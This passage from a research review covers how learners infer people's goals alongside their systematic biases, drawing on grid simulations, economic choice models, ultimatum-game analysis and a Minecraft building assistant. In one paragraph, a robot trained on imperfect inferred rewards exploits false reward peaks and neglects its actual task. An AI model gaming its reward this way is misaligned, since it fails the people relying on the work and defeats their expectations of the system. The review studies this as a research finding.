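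The method with known rewards first trains the network on 7,000 grids for which it has both the person's policy and her rewards. It then freezes the weights and infers her rewards on the other 1,000 grids.

The method that assumes near-optimality isn't given the person's rewards, so it generates 7,000 further grids, computes what an optimal agent would do on them, and trains the planner network to copy that agent. Next, it freezes the network's weights and makes a first estimate of the person's rewards on all 8,000 of her grids. It then unfreezes the weights and adjusts the planner and rewards together until they match her behaviour. The assumption determines only the starting point, in the hope that small steps from an optimal planner will lead to an explanation of her behaviour in which she is roughly competent.

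For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a noisily rational agent and never let it adapt to the person. They scored every method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan collected.

| Learner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
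| Assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, from an arbitrary start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But the first two columns show that most of this advantage has little to do with systematic bias. When people had biases but no noise, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning how they planned. When people were noisy, learning their goals and planner together, starting from an optimal planner, worked about as well as assuming noisy rationality. Learning the planner therefore helped mainly because the researchers didn't have to know whether the person was noisy.

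The clear exceptions are the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners. With known rewards, the learner recovered almost 99 per cent of the reward for each, compared with about 75 per cent for the learner that assumed noisy rationality. Learning a systematic bias from data clearly helped in these cases, but it depended on knowing the rewards for 7,000 grids.

The scoring also tolerated large errors in the inferred goals. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality worked so well for the noiseless people because most of them eventually reach the best square and stay there. A learner that identifies this square can collect nearly all the reward even if it is wrong about everything else the person wants, whereas few human goals can be almost fully met by getting one thing right.

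### Better prediction, worse goals

The learner in the last row of the table had the same network, 8,000 demonstrations and training procedure as the one above it. The only difference was that it did not start from an optimal planner, and it recovered almost nothing.

The learner with the arbitrary start failed to recover the rewards, but this did not show in its predictions. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how often each learner correctly predicted the person's next move on the new grids. For the optimal person, the learner with the arbitrary start was right 72 per cent of the time, though it had recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward. The learner with the optimal start was right 64 per cent of the time and had recovered 88.5 per cent. For all twelve people, the learner with the arbitrary start predicted best but recovered the least reward,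 apart from a variant that also began arbitrarily and scored slightly below zero.

This result illustrates the impossibility theorem in practice. Without the optimal start, gradient descent can find any planner and any rewards that jointly reproduce the behaviour. This freedom lets it fit the data better, but the inferred rewards are meaningful only in combination with the planner network learned alongside them. A score near zero suggests that these rewards had hardly any connection with the true ones. If the learner had simply inverted the person's goals, an optimal planner using its rewards would have headed for the penalties and scored far below zero.

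The test used new grids, so this learner was predicting moves around walls it had never seen. It had therefore learned something real about how the person behaves, rather than memorising what they did. A sceptic could dismiss the degenerate decompositions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof as elaborate memorisation, but that objection doesn't apply here. A developer who chose among the five learners by accuracy would have picked this one, even though its rewards were useless.

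### The price of a learned planner

The network is also only an approximate planner. To measure what this costs, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact version of value iteration, softened slightly so that gradient descent could still work through it. For the optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward. The network recovered 86.9 per cent when it learned from known rewards and 88.5 per cent when it started from an optimal planner. (The paper's text gives 86.2 for the latter, which in its table belongs to a variant that adjusts planner and rewards in turn.)

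More surprisingly, the exact planner also did better for the people with biases. Although it treated the six people without noise as close to optimal, it averaged 96 per cent across them, compared with 87 per cent for the networks that had learned these people's habits. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from planning approximately, and that for the foreseeable future designers will need to combine learning with what psychologists already know.

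That conclusion holds only for people without noise. For noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48 per cent, and for two of them it recovered less than 9 per cent, because it treated random slips as deliberate choices. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would presumably have done much better, but the study did not include one. The exact planner was also the worst of all at predicting moves. Its accuracy was about 26 per cent for the optimal person, whose rewards it had recovered almost perfectly.

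### What each assumption costs

The near-optimality assumption doesn't require anyone to tell the learner what people want. It is also weaker than the usual assumption of noisy rationality, since the planner can move away from its starting point to fit systematic mistakes. When several accounts of a person's behaviour fit equally well, the assumption leads the learner to choose the one in which she is good at getting what she wants. This is the right choice if she is roughly competent, but if she reliably does the wrong thing, as a smoker who wishes to quit does every day, the learner will choose the wrong account and more data will not correct it.

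A learner that is told people's rewards can model them even if they are far from competent. If it sees someone walk into a penalty on thousands of grids and knows each time that it is a penalty, it can learn that she walks into penalties. But somebody has to provide the rewards, and in this study the learner needed them for seven grids in eight. A researcher can get them by setting people a task and a score, but then has to assume that the score is what they care about. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although it is easier to defend for a simple game than for someone's whole life.

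Both methods also assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have habits and rules of thumb specific to particular tasks. For example, the designers of a household robot could be confident about what a woman wants when she tells it to wash the dishes or leave her mail alone, so they would use those tasks to learn how well she chooses. If she chooses well in those tasks but badly about chest pain, the robot will trust her about the chest pain too.

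### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that when a learner already knows exactly how someone errs, inferring her goals is often easier than inferring those of a perfectly rational person. They had expected it to be harder.

They produced biases systematically by altering the *Bellman equation*, the rule that value iteration applies in each round:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

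The value V of a situation s is the highest expected total reward that any action a can achieve. For each action, this total is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′, averaged over the possible next situations according to their probabilities P. A person can make mistakes in any part of this calculation.

| Part of the equation | What they changed | The resulting person |
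|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replaced it with a noisy choice | Noisily rational |
| The probabilities | Made likely outcomes even likelier, or less so | Over- or underestimates her control over events |
| The probabilities | Tilted them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward | Compressed large amounts and gave losses a different weight from gains | Averse to losses, insensitive to scale |
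| The sum | Replaced it with the larger of present and future | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| The discounting | Lowered γ, cut planning off after a few steps, or used hyperbolic discounting | Short-sighted in one of three ways |

The first tests used 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the learner calculated the exact probability of each one from up to 30 of her actions. The learner used no neural network, so any difference in the results came from the person's behaviour and not from flaws in the software. The score was the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

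Every bias except the one that distorts rewards made the simulated person's goals easier to infer than a rational person's, at least at some settings. A suitable amount of optimism helped most. However, many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, and the statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias. The result therefore doesn't show that irrationality usually makes goals easier to infer.

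A rational person often does the same thing whatever her exact goals are. Suppose she chooses again and again between nothing and an option worth 1, 2 or 3 units to her. If she is rational, she always takes the option, so an observer can't tell which value is right. If she is noisily rational with a noise level of 1, she takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time respectively, so an observer can infer the value from how often she takes it.

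Chan and colleagues express this as *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the person's policy reduces uncertainty about her rewards:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy).

For N equally likely rewards, the uncertainty about the reward, H(reward), is log N. In this example, a rational person's policy is the same for every reward, so seeing it removes none of this uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. A noisily rational person's policy is different for each reward, so seeing it removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is log N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the difference in mutual information between the two people has no upper limit.

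The extra information helps the robot if it has to act in new circumstances. If the option came with an even chance of losing 2 units instead of gaining its usual value, the woman should take it if that value is 3 and refuse it if that value is 1. A robot that had only seen a rational person accept the option could not infer whether the value was 3 or 1.

The argument assumes that the learner sees the exact probabilities of the person's choices, which soon become hard to measure. With a noise level of 1, someone offered an option worth 10 turns it down about 5 times in 100,000, and someone offered one worth 11 turns it down about 2 times in 100,000, so a learner would have to watch a huge number of choices to tell the two values apart. The argument also assumes that the learner knows the noise level, since choices alone reveal only the ratio of value to noise. A learner that has to estimate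 the person's reliability as well as her goals loses much of the advantage.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation, where a driver wants to merge between two cars and the learner has to work out how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever of four weights she puts on speed, so watching her leaves the learner's log loss at 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would have without seeing anything. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but swings off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. Watching her reduces the log loss to 0.690, about what it would be if the learner had ruled out two of the four weights.

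A short-sighted driver is easier for a robot to understand, but she drives much worse. The robot can learn from her mistakes how strongly she feels. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might help a robot that will later make its own decisions, but it would be a bad idea for one that relies on people's decisions to stop it from doing harm.

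### When it is better not to infer anything

In the second half of the study, the learner assumed noisy rationality, as most methods do, but the person had one of the other biases. This mismatch hurt its inferences about her goals far more than any difference between correctly modelled biases did. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

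Data can make a learner worse off by making it confident in the wrong reward function. With 64 equally likely reward functions, a learner that has seen no data gives the true one a probability of 1 in 64, which is a log loss of 4.2. If misleading evidence reduces that probability to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises to 6.9. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A noisily rational person would do that only if the nearby reward were worth nearly as much as the larger one, so a learner that assumes she is noisily rational infers that it is.

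The two studies use different measures, which helps explain why this result looks much worse than the one from the larger grids, where assuming noisy rationality still recovered 80 per cent of the reward. A learner can badly misjudge how much each square is worth and still send its planner to the best one. Such errors increase log loss, but they affect the percentage of reward collected only when they change the planner's choice. The percentage is more relevant for a robot that only repeats familiar tasks, while a robot that has to weigh one of a person's interests against another needs to know how much each is worth.

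When Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better in many cases than when it assumed noisy rationality. The same was true when it was given the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's warning about tiny errors in discounting, which covers all possible reward functions, whereas here there were only 64. The experiments suggest that a rough idea of how someone errs is useful when her possible goals are few and simple.

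### Whether better software removes the problem

By the time of Chan and colleagues' study, there were two possible explanations for the modest results on the larger grids. Either biases were hard to learn, or the value iteration network was a poor tool for learning them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence for the second explanation. It drops the learned planner and instead trains a network, on examples where the rewards are known, to estimate a person's rewards directly from her policy.

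Schwarzer and colleagues tested the new method on the same type of grid with the same twelve simulated people, and reused the original code for the older methods as far as they could. They used 5,000 grids with known rewards for training and another 2,000 to check progress. The new method recovered nearly all the reward for every person, and in each case it matched or beat the older method that learned a planner from known rewards. They think the new method has an advantage because the older one had to imitate the person's planning and then work backwards through an imperfect imitation.

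The method also works outside grids. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 0 means the object got no closer to the target and 1 means it was there throughout. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less.

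In other tests the demonstrator reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the target. This hardly mattered, because the network could learn to reverse the error. Random movements did more harm than consistent mistakes, since they destroy information about the target. This fits the finding that a known irrationality need not hide a person's goals. Assuming that people act nearly optimally fails for someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, but a learner can infer her goals correctly if it has seen enough examples labelled with the true goals.

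The method still needs training examples with known rewards, which in these experiments came from simulators. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the method approaches the best possible estimate as the number of examples grows, provided the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. If people make different mistakes when their goals are unknown, the guarantee no longer holds. The standard robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score on the harder task fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labels left gaps, the inferred rewards sometimes contained false peaks, and a robot trained on them learned to exploit these peaks instead of doing the task.

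Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, also make progress by assuming part of the answer. They treat the goal as known and estimate only the bias. Their simulated drivers can pay attention to only some of what is on the road, and may tend to overlook ice, cones or parked cars. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, recorded 125 trips by each, and tried to recover the strength of every tendency.

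The researchers inferred a tendency to overlook cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a cone lost the driver 10 points, while hitting a parked car lost her 100. In their model, a driver weighs her habits against what she could lose by not looking, and the danger from a parked car usually outweighs the habit of overlooking it. The habit therefore seldom affects what she does, and it does little harm on familiar roads. But a learner that has never seen the habit affect her driving can't infer how strong it is, or what would happen somewhere she misjudged the danger.

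Another approach is to compare several people who want the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each person a noise level and a personal bias, and adds the bias to a reward function that they all share. Behaviour depends only on the sum, so a learner could raise the shared reward for some outcome by one, lower everyone's bias towards it by one, and predict exactly the same actions. The learner needs something more to separate the two, such as an assumption that biases are small or average out. People who share a mistake would then appear to share a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that a learner can recover suitable rewards from several imperfect demonstrators if their behaviour either is close enough to optimal or covers enough of the possible situations. In the second case,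 none of them has to be nearly optimal.

Language models offer a different source of assumptions, because they have learned from a large amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), simulated agents walk towards restaurants that may turn out to be closed. A language model suggests what an agent might prefer and estimates how likely each move would be given that preference. The program then updates the probability of each preference as the agent moves. The language model replaces a planner that someone would otherwise have to write. The study compares the program's conclusions with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. This is a good test of reasoning about ordinary choices, but it does not show whether a language model can tell an unusual goal from an unusual error.

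In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used language models to simulate people. They instructed the models to act as 24 characters with different priorities, such as their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality or the environment, in three games where these priorities conflict. From the choices, they estimated what each character valued and how its decisions fell short of optimal planning, for example by planning only one step ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. Estimating the two together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and the inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions.

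However, the instructions are not quite a known reward function. Abels and colleagues point out that a character told to care about the environment may express concern when asked but still put its own payoff first. When the inferred priorities differ from the instructions, either the inference is wrong or the language model never adopted the goal, and researchers cannot tell which from its choices. The experiment therefore has some of the same uncertainty as a study of real people.

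So the inaccuracy of learned planners, which Shah and colleagues emphasised in 2019, is no longer the main obstacle, at least on their own test. An observer still needs an assumption about how people choose. In October 2026, Biechy and colleagues proved that some biased users behave exactly like unbiased ones, a result that holds however good the observer's software is. They leave open whether an observer could identify a bias that grows with the user's confidence just by watching the user, so some biases may be easier to detect than the fixed ones in their proof.

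### What a simulation leaves out

Experiments on simulated people cannot show that real people err in the same ways. Shah and colleagues call the lack of human data a core limitation of their study and say that people may have systematic faults quite unlike the five they chose. Psychologists have found that people overestimate the chance of events that are recent or easy to recall, but these effects depend so heavily on context that Shah and colleagues saw no obvious way to reproduce them on a grid, so they used general over- and underconfidence instead. Chan and colleagues found their biases by going through the terms of an equation. Both sets therefore favour errors that are easy to write as a single change to an otherwise perfect planner, and such errors are probably easier than most to learn.

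The simulated goals are simple as well. Each person's goals are a list of numbers that somebody typed in. They never change, and she can always compare any two things she wants. A learner that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed with real people, so the failures are better evidence about real people than the successes are. The most important failure is the learner that predicted best but recovered almost none of the reward, because with real people researchers can often score only prediction.

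*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward function together with a planning depth that varies from moment to moment. Compared with a standard method, it raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55 to 65 per cent on the road and from 63 to 72 per cent on the highway. In the grid experiments, prediction accuracy rose from 64 to 72 per cent while nearly all the reward was lost. Nothing suggests that the same happened here, since this planner has far less freedom than the one that failed, but a higher prediction score could not have revealed such a loss.

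## Studies of real people and of systems trained on their behaviour

Researchers who study real people don't have to invent the errors, as they do in simulations, but they have no true reward function to check their answer against. Many studies check predictions instead. In one that Rawat and Rust describe, Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the trips they had held back. This accuracy doesn't establish that the inferred preferences were right, because the grid simulations showed that a learner can predict well while recovering almost none of the reward.

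Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A woman who picks tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee 27 per cent then gets −0.31 for tea and −1.31 for coffee, and a noisily rational person with those rewards and a noise level of 1 would behave exactly as she does. The fit is perfect in every situation, including those where her choices have later consequences, yet the rewards are only a record of her habits.

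In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) grade evidence with this problem in mind. Testing a model on held-back trips shows how well it predicts travel by the same population on the same network, while testing it in a different setting shows whether it transfers. To test whether a method has recovered what travellers want, researchers need either an intervention or data generated from known goals. Tran and colleagues find that transport research still has little evidence from interventions or from transfer between networks.

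Researchers who study real people have therefore used substitutes for the missing reward function: other people's judgements, the subjects' own statements about what they expect, goals assigned by the experimenter, and ratings.

### Other people's judgement as the standard

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and time-inconsistency together from short walks around a grid of restaurants. They then asked people to interpret the same walks and compared their answers with the program's.

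On one walk, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so this was an inefficient way to get either meal. The program can model this as temptation. It divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how heavily she discounts the future. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 50 to her and the cafe meal is worth 100. At the start, the nearer donut shop is five steps away and the cafe is nine, so they are worth 8.3 and 10 to her, and she sets off for the cafe. Later she is one step from the second donut shop and four from the cafe. The donut is now worth 25 and the meal 20, so she gets the donut. Alice is a naive planner, like those in the grid simulations, and does not foresee that her preference will change. On another walk, Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar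 tastes, takes a longer route to avoid the donuts.

The program describes an agent by what she likes, which places she believes are open, how noisily she chooses, how strongly she discounts the future, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. It starts by treating every value in a fixed range as equally likely, then updates on how probable the walk would be under each combination. After Alice's walk, the two main possibilities are that she chooses very noisily or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed and she may not know it, her detour has a further explanation, which is that she might have been heading there.

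The program can learn about goals and errors at once because its designers listed in advance the errors it may consider, and that list includes none of the degenerate decompositions.

In one test, an agent took three walks and ended up at the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The program put the probability that she prefers the cafe at 59 per cent, because on her one visit there she took the roundabout route of someone avoiding temptation. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts, as a simple count of her choices would suggest, and had to treat the detour as random.

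Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also decided that she preferred the cafe. This is weak evidence that people agree with the program, although Evans and colleagues present it as agreement. They give a margin of 7 points either way, but the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. With either margin, the judges may have been evenly divided. The 54 per cent is also a share of judges, whereas the program's 59 per cent is its confidence in a single answer. If every judge had been 59 per cent confident that she preferred the cafe, all 50 would have chosen it.

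Their other two experiments support them better. They showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested she liked the cafe, and asked them to rate four explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier walks. The researchers sorted these into four main categories, and for both walks the people and the program ranked the same three as most plausible. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time-inconsistency, which can produce these walks only if the agent's tastes fall within a narrow range.

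Ordinary observers evidently explain odd behaviour by specific errors, and seldom by noise. But Alice and Beth are fictional, so the only real people in the study are the judges. The experiments test whether a program's assumptions about error match people's assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann think a machine would need in any case. The experiments cannot test whether those assumptions are right about anyone, and Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work. Nor do they test whether an error seen in one task recurs in another. The program uses one discount rate for all three walks, and nobody checked whether a real person who gives in to donuts also, for example, withdraws her savings early.

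### Asking people what they expect

Economists mostly study decisions that matter to the people who make them, such as whether a family in a malarial district buys a mosquito net. A family that does not buy one may dislike sleeping under nets, expect little malaria, or care little about next month. A dynamic choice model is supposed to separate these explanations, but behaviour supplies far too few numbers to do it. By Rawat and Rust's count, a model with ten situations and three actions has 321 unknowns, and the person's behaviour supplies only 20 numbers from which to work them out. Of the unknowns, 300 describe her beliefs about what her actions will lead to.

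The usual remedy is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the probabilities from records of what happened, and they often assume a discount factor as well. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. They point out that newer machine learning methods never estimate the probabilities but still make the assumption implicitly. The assumption rules out many of the errors a robot would need to know about. If the family underestimates its risk of malaria, a model that assumes its beliefs are accurate can explain the family's choices only by its tastes or impatience.

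To measure impatience, economists look for something that changes a choice's later effects without changing its immediate ones. They call the assumption that such a thing exists an *exclusion restriction*. For example, news that the authorities will drain a nearby swamp next year makes a mosquito net less useful in future but no less comfortable tonight. If the news changes what families buy, they must care about next year, and the size of the change should indicate how much they care.

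Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this intuition is only partly right. Each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but the equation can have more than one solution, though only finitely many. The same purchases might then fit both a patient family and an impatient one. The restriction also rules out some patterns of choice, so it can be tested against data, whereas the unrestricted model fits too many patterns to be tested in this way.

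Time-inconsistency adds a second unknown. Economists usually represent it by multiplying the value of everything in the future by a single number, on top of ordinary discounting. They write this number as β, but β already stands for the noise level here, so this report calls it the *present-bias factor*. A person with a factor of 1 is consistent over time. With a factor of 0.5, a person values a benefit tomorrow at about half what it would be worth today, but values a benefit in 30 days almost the same as one in 31.

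*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that exclusion restrictions usually determine both numbers for people who foresee their own inconsistency. But the estimates are hard to make precise, because exclusion restrictions poorly capture reversals, the clearest sign of present bias. A reversal occurs, for example, when someone plans to wait for a larger sum and then takes the smaller one. *A comment on "Estimating dynamic discrete choice models with hyperbolic discounting"*, by Abbring and Daljord, shows that an earlier proof by Fang and Wang is incorrect and incomplete, and that their definition of "generic" identification covers models that the data never identify.

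#### Mosquito nets in Odisha

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, asked people what they expected instead of assuming rational expectations. They studied households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated nets on credit and later pay to have the insecticide renewed. Although the households reported that malaria would cost them a great deal and that the nets worked, nearly half did not buy any.

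The answers about expectations serve as the exclusion restriction. If two households are in the same circumstances but one expects more malaria, that expectation cannot make a net cheaper or more comfortable today. If that household buys more readily, it must be responding to the future, and the strength of its response indicates how much weight it gives the future. The model has three periods. The last has no future to consider, so choices in that period reveal what a household wants from moment to moment, and the researchers work backwards from there.

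They also asked households questions designed to reveal time preferences, and used the answers as imperfect signals of whether a household was consistent, naive or sophisticated. This also assumes that, given a household's type and circumstances, its answers carry no further information about what it will buy.

Mahajan and colleagues estimate that about a third of the households were consistent, half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of the present-bias factor are 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. Ordinary discounting aside, a naive household would therefore value 100 rupees of future benefit at 6 rupees. The researchers estimate that the median extra cost of malaria due to present bias is about four times the price of a net. A naive household would value a future loss of that size at only about a quarter of the price of a net, and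 a sophisticated one at about two thirds, so neither would pay the full price to avoid it.

These numbers explain the low demand, but they are extreme, and other problems could produce similar behaviour. A household that is short of cash this month may take a small sum now over a larger one later even if its preferences are consistent over time. The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, in the most general version of their model, the data give only a range for the time preferences of naive households, and getting a single figure such as 0.06 requires further assumptions. They also find that assuming all types of household get the same enjoyment from the same things makes the estimated present bias even stronger. Their simulations show that the method recovers the right numbers from samples of this size when its assumptions hold, but simulations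 cannot show that the assumptions hold in Odisha.

Describing the result as under-investment also makes the normative assumption that the household's patient plans express what it wants and its impatient purchases do not. Few people would object to that assumption when the subject is malaria, but the choice data are also consistent with the view that these households did not care much about the future.

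The study comes close to testing whether a diagnosis made from one decision holds for another. Households could choose a contract that bundled the net with two future renewals of the insecticide, which would protect them from their own later reluctance to pay. Naive households bought this contract more often than sophisticated ones did, although economists commonly treat choosing such a commitment as proof of sophistication, since only someone who foresees temptation would pay to remove it. Either the study's classification of households is wrong or the usual inference from commitment is. If the inference is wrong, a robot that relied on it would misjudge who understands their own weaknesses.

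There is better evidence that predictions carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin and by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who fitted choice models to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. Tran and colleagues ask for this sort of intervention, and a model that had only memorised habits would probably fail the test. The test still checks what people do, so two accounts that predict the same response to the treatment would both pass, even if they differ on what is good for people. Rawat and Rust add that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little to extend these methods to people who optimise badly, or to work out whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

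### Two explanations for one refusal

In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the Proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and another, the Responder, accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but in experiments real Responders often reject splits that seem unfair. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton compares two explanations. The Responder may dislike being treated unfairly, which is a preference. Or she may think that she could meet this Proposer again and refuse in order to build a reputation, which is a mistake if the game is anonymous and played only once.

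In Clifton's model, any offer below 0.4 of the money is unfair. Accepting an unfair offer lowers the Responder's payoff by F because she resents it, and rejecting it gives her I, the future benefit she expects from a reputation for toughness. She therefore accepts an unfair offer s only if s is greater than F + I. A proud Responder might have F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and a strategic one F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. Both reject everything below 0.2 and accept everything above it, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choices, however many games they played.

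Suppose an assistant can accept offers on the Responder's behalf, and she is about to refuse an offer of 0.1 in a game that will certainly not be repeated. Accepting is worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 to the proud Responder, so she is right to refuse, but it is worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the strategic Responder, so her refusal is an error. Overriding the refusal would help the strategic Responder and harm the proud one by the same amount.

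Clifton considers a Proposer who has watched many games and must now make an offer in what everyone knows is the last round. The proud Responder will now accept anything above 0.15 and the strategic one anything above 0.05. If the Proposer is 90 per cent sure that the Responder is strategic, its best offer is just above 0.05, which yields about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average. The safe offer, just above 0.15, yields about 0.85 because both types accept it. If the Responder is proud, she refuses the lower offer and both get nothing. Below about 89.5 per cent confidence, the safe offer is better. But a Proposer who starts out too confident will stay that way, because every game it watches is equally likely whether the Responder is proud or strategic.

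The numbers are Clifton's own and don't come from real players. A researcher studying real players could do what Mahajan and colleagues did and ask the Responder whether she expects to meet the Proposer again, but she may have a reason not to answer honestly. As Clifton points out, bargainers sometimes deliberately hide what they want, and a reputation for pride is less useful to someone who admits she is bluffing. Experimenters keep players anonymous to remove this motive, but that works only if the players act on what they have been told. Someone used to dealing with neighbours she will meet again may refuse unfair offers out of habit, so her error in the laboratory would come from a rule that works well in her daily life.

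### Giving people a goal

A researcher who tells people what to achieve can count their mistakes directly. Sometimes the rules of a game already set the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With this and some assumptions about the form of servers' beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs led these players to serve suboptimally. Hong and colleagues also knew the target of the people who played Lunar Lander in their study, so they could measure how far the inferred landing pad was from the real one.

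The assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft comes from a larger study of this kind. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Each builder saw a house, chosen at random from a collection, as a transparent blueprint over the game. People built alone in half the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. Every correct change to a block counts as +1 and every incorrect one as −1, so an observer with the blueprint can see each mistake as it happens.

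Laidlaw and colleagues needed this data because an assistant that learns by practising with a simulated partner will only be as good as the simulation. They built eight models of how a person acts given a blueprint, so each is a planner in the sense used here. Two pursued the goal as well as they could, and one of these was trained in a way that approximates noisy rationality. Three copied the recorded actions, one using the sessions without help, one the sessions with help, and one both. The last three combined the two approaches by searching ahead for actions that would complete the house, starting from those the copying model predicted were likely.

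| Model of the person | Typical probability it gave to the person's actual move | Share of the house built in 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | About 1 in 200,000 | 99% | 100% |
| Goal-seeking with search | About 1 in 900 | 100% | 100% |
| Copying, all sessions | About 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Copying plus search, all sessions | About 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

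The probabilities are converted from the average prediction error that the paper reports for people building alone. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so the approximately noisily rational model predicted people less well than a random guess among them would have. The model was far better at building than people are, so it gave almost no probability to the slow, roundabout things they do. This is one version of the model with one amount of noise, and more noise would have made it less confident in its wrong predictions. But more noise could hardly have made it build like a person, because people depart from the best plan in systematic ways.

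The copying models, by contrast, predicted single moves best, but their small errors accumulated until they were building much more slowly than the people they had copied. Predictions improved when a model could use the person's earlier actions in the session. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this lets one model represent players of different skill, since a few minutes of play are enough to tell how good someone is.

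The combined model came closest to human performance overall, partly because the researchers tuned it to do so. One setting controls how far the model's search may depart from the copied habits. Giving the search more freedom made the model build faster than people but predict them less well, while restricting it made the predictions slightly better but the building too slow. The researchers used an intermediate setting for their assistant's practice partner.

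The assistant has no access to the blueprint. It uses its partner's actions to estimate which block belongs in each place, predicts the partner's next actions, and plans with both estimates. With the combined model as its partner, it built about 26 per cent of each house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert human helper built about 3 per cent. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with each of the eight models and tested them with all the others, those trained with the two purely goal-seeking models did worst.

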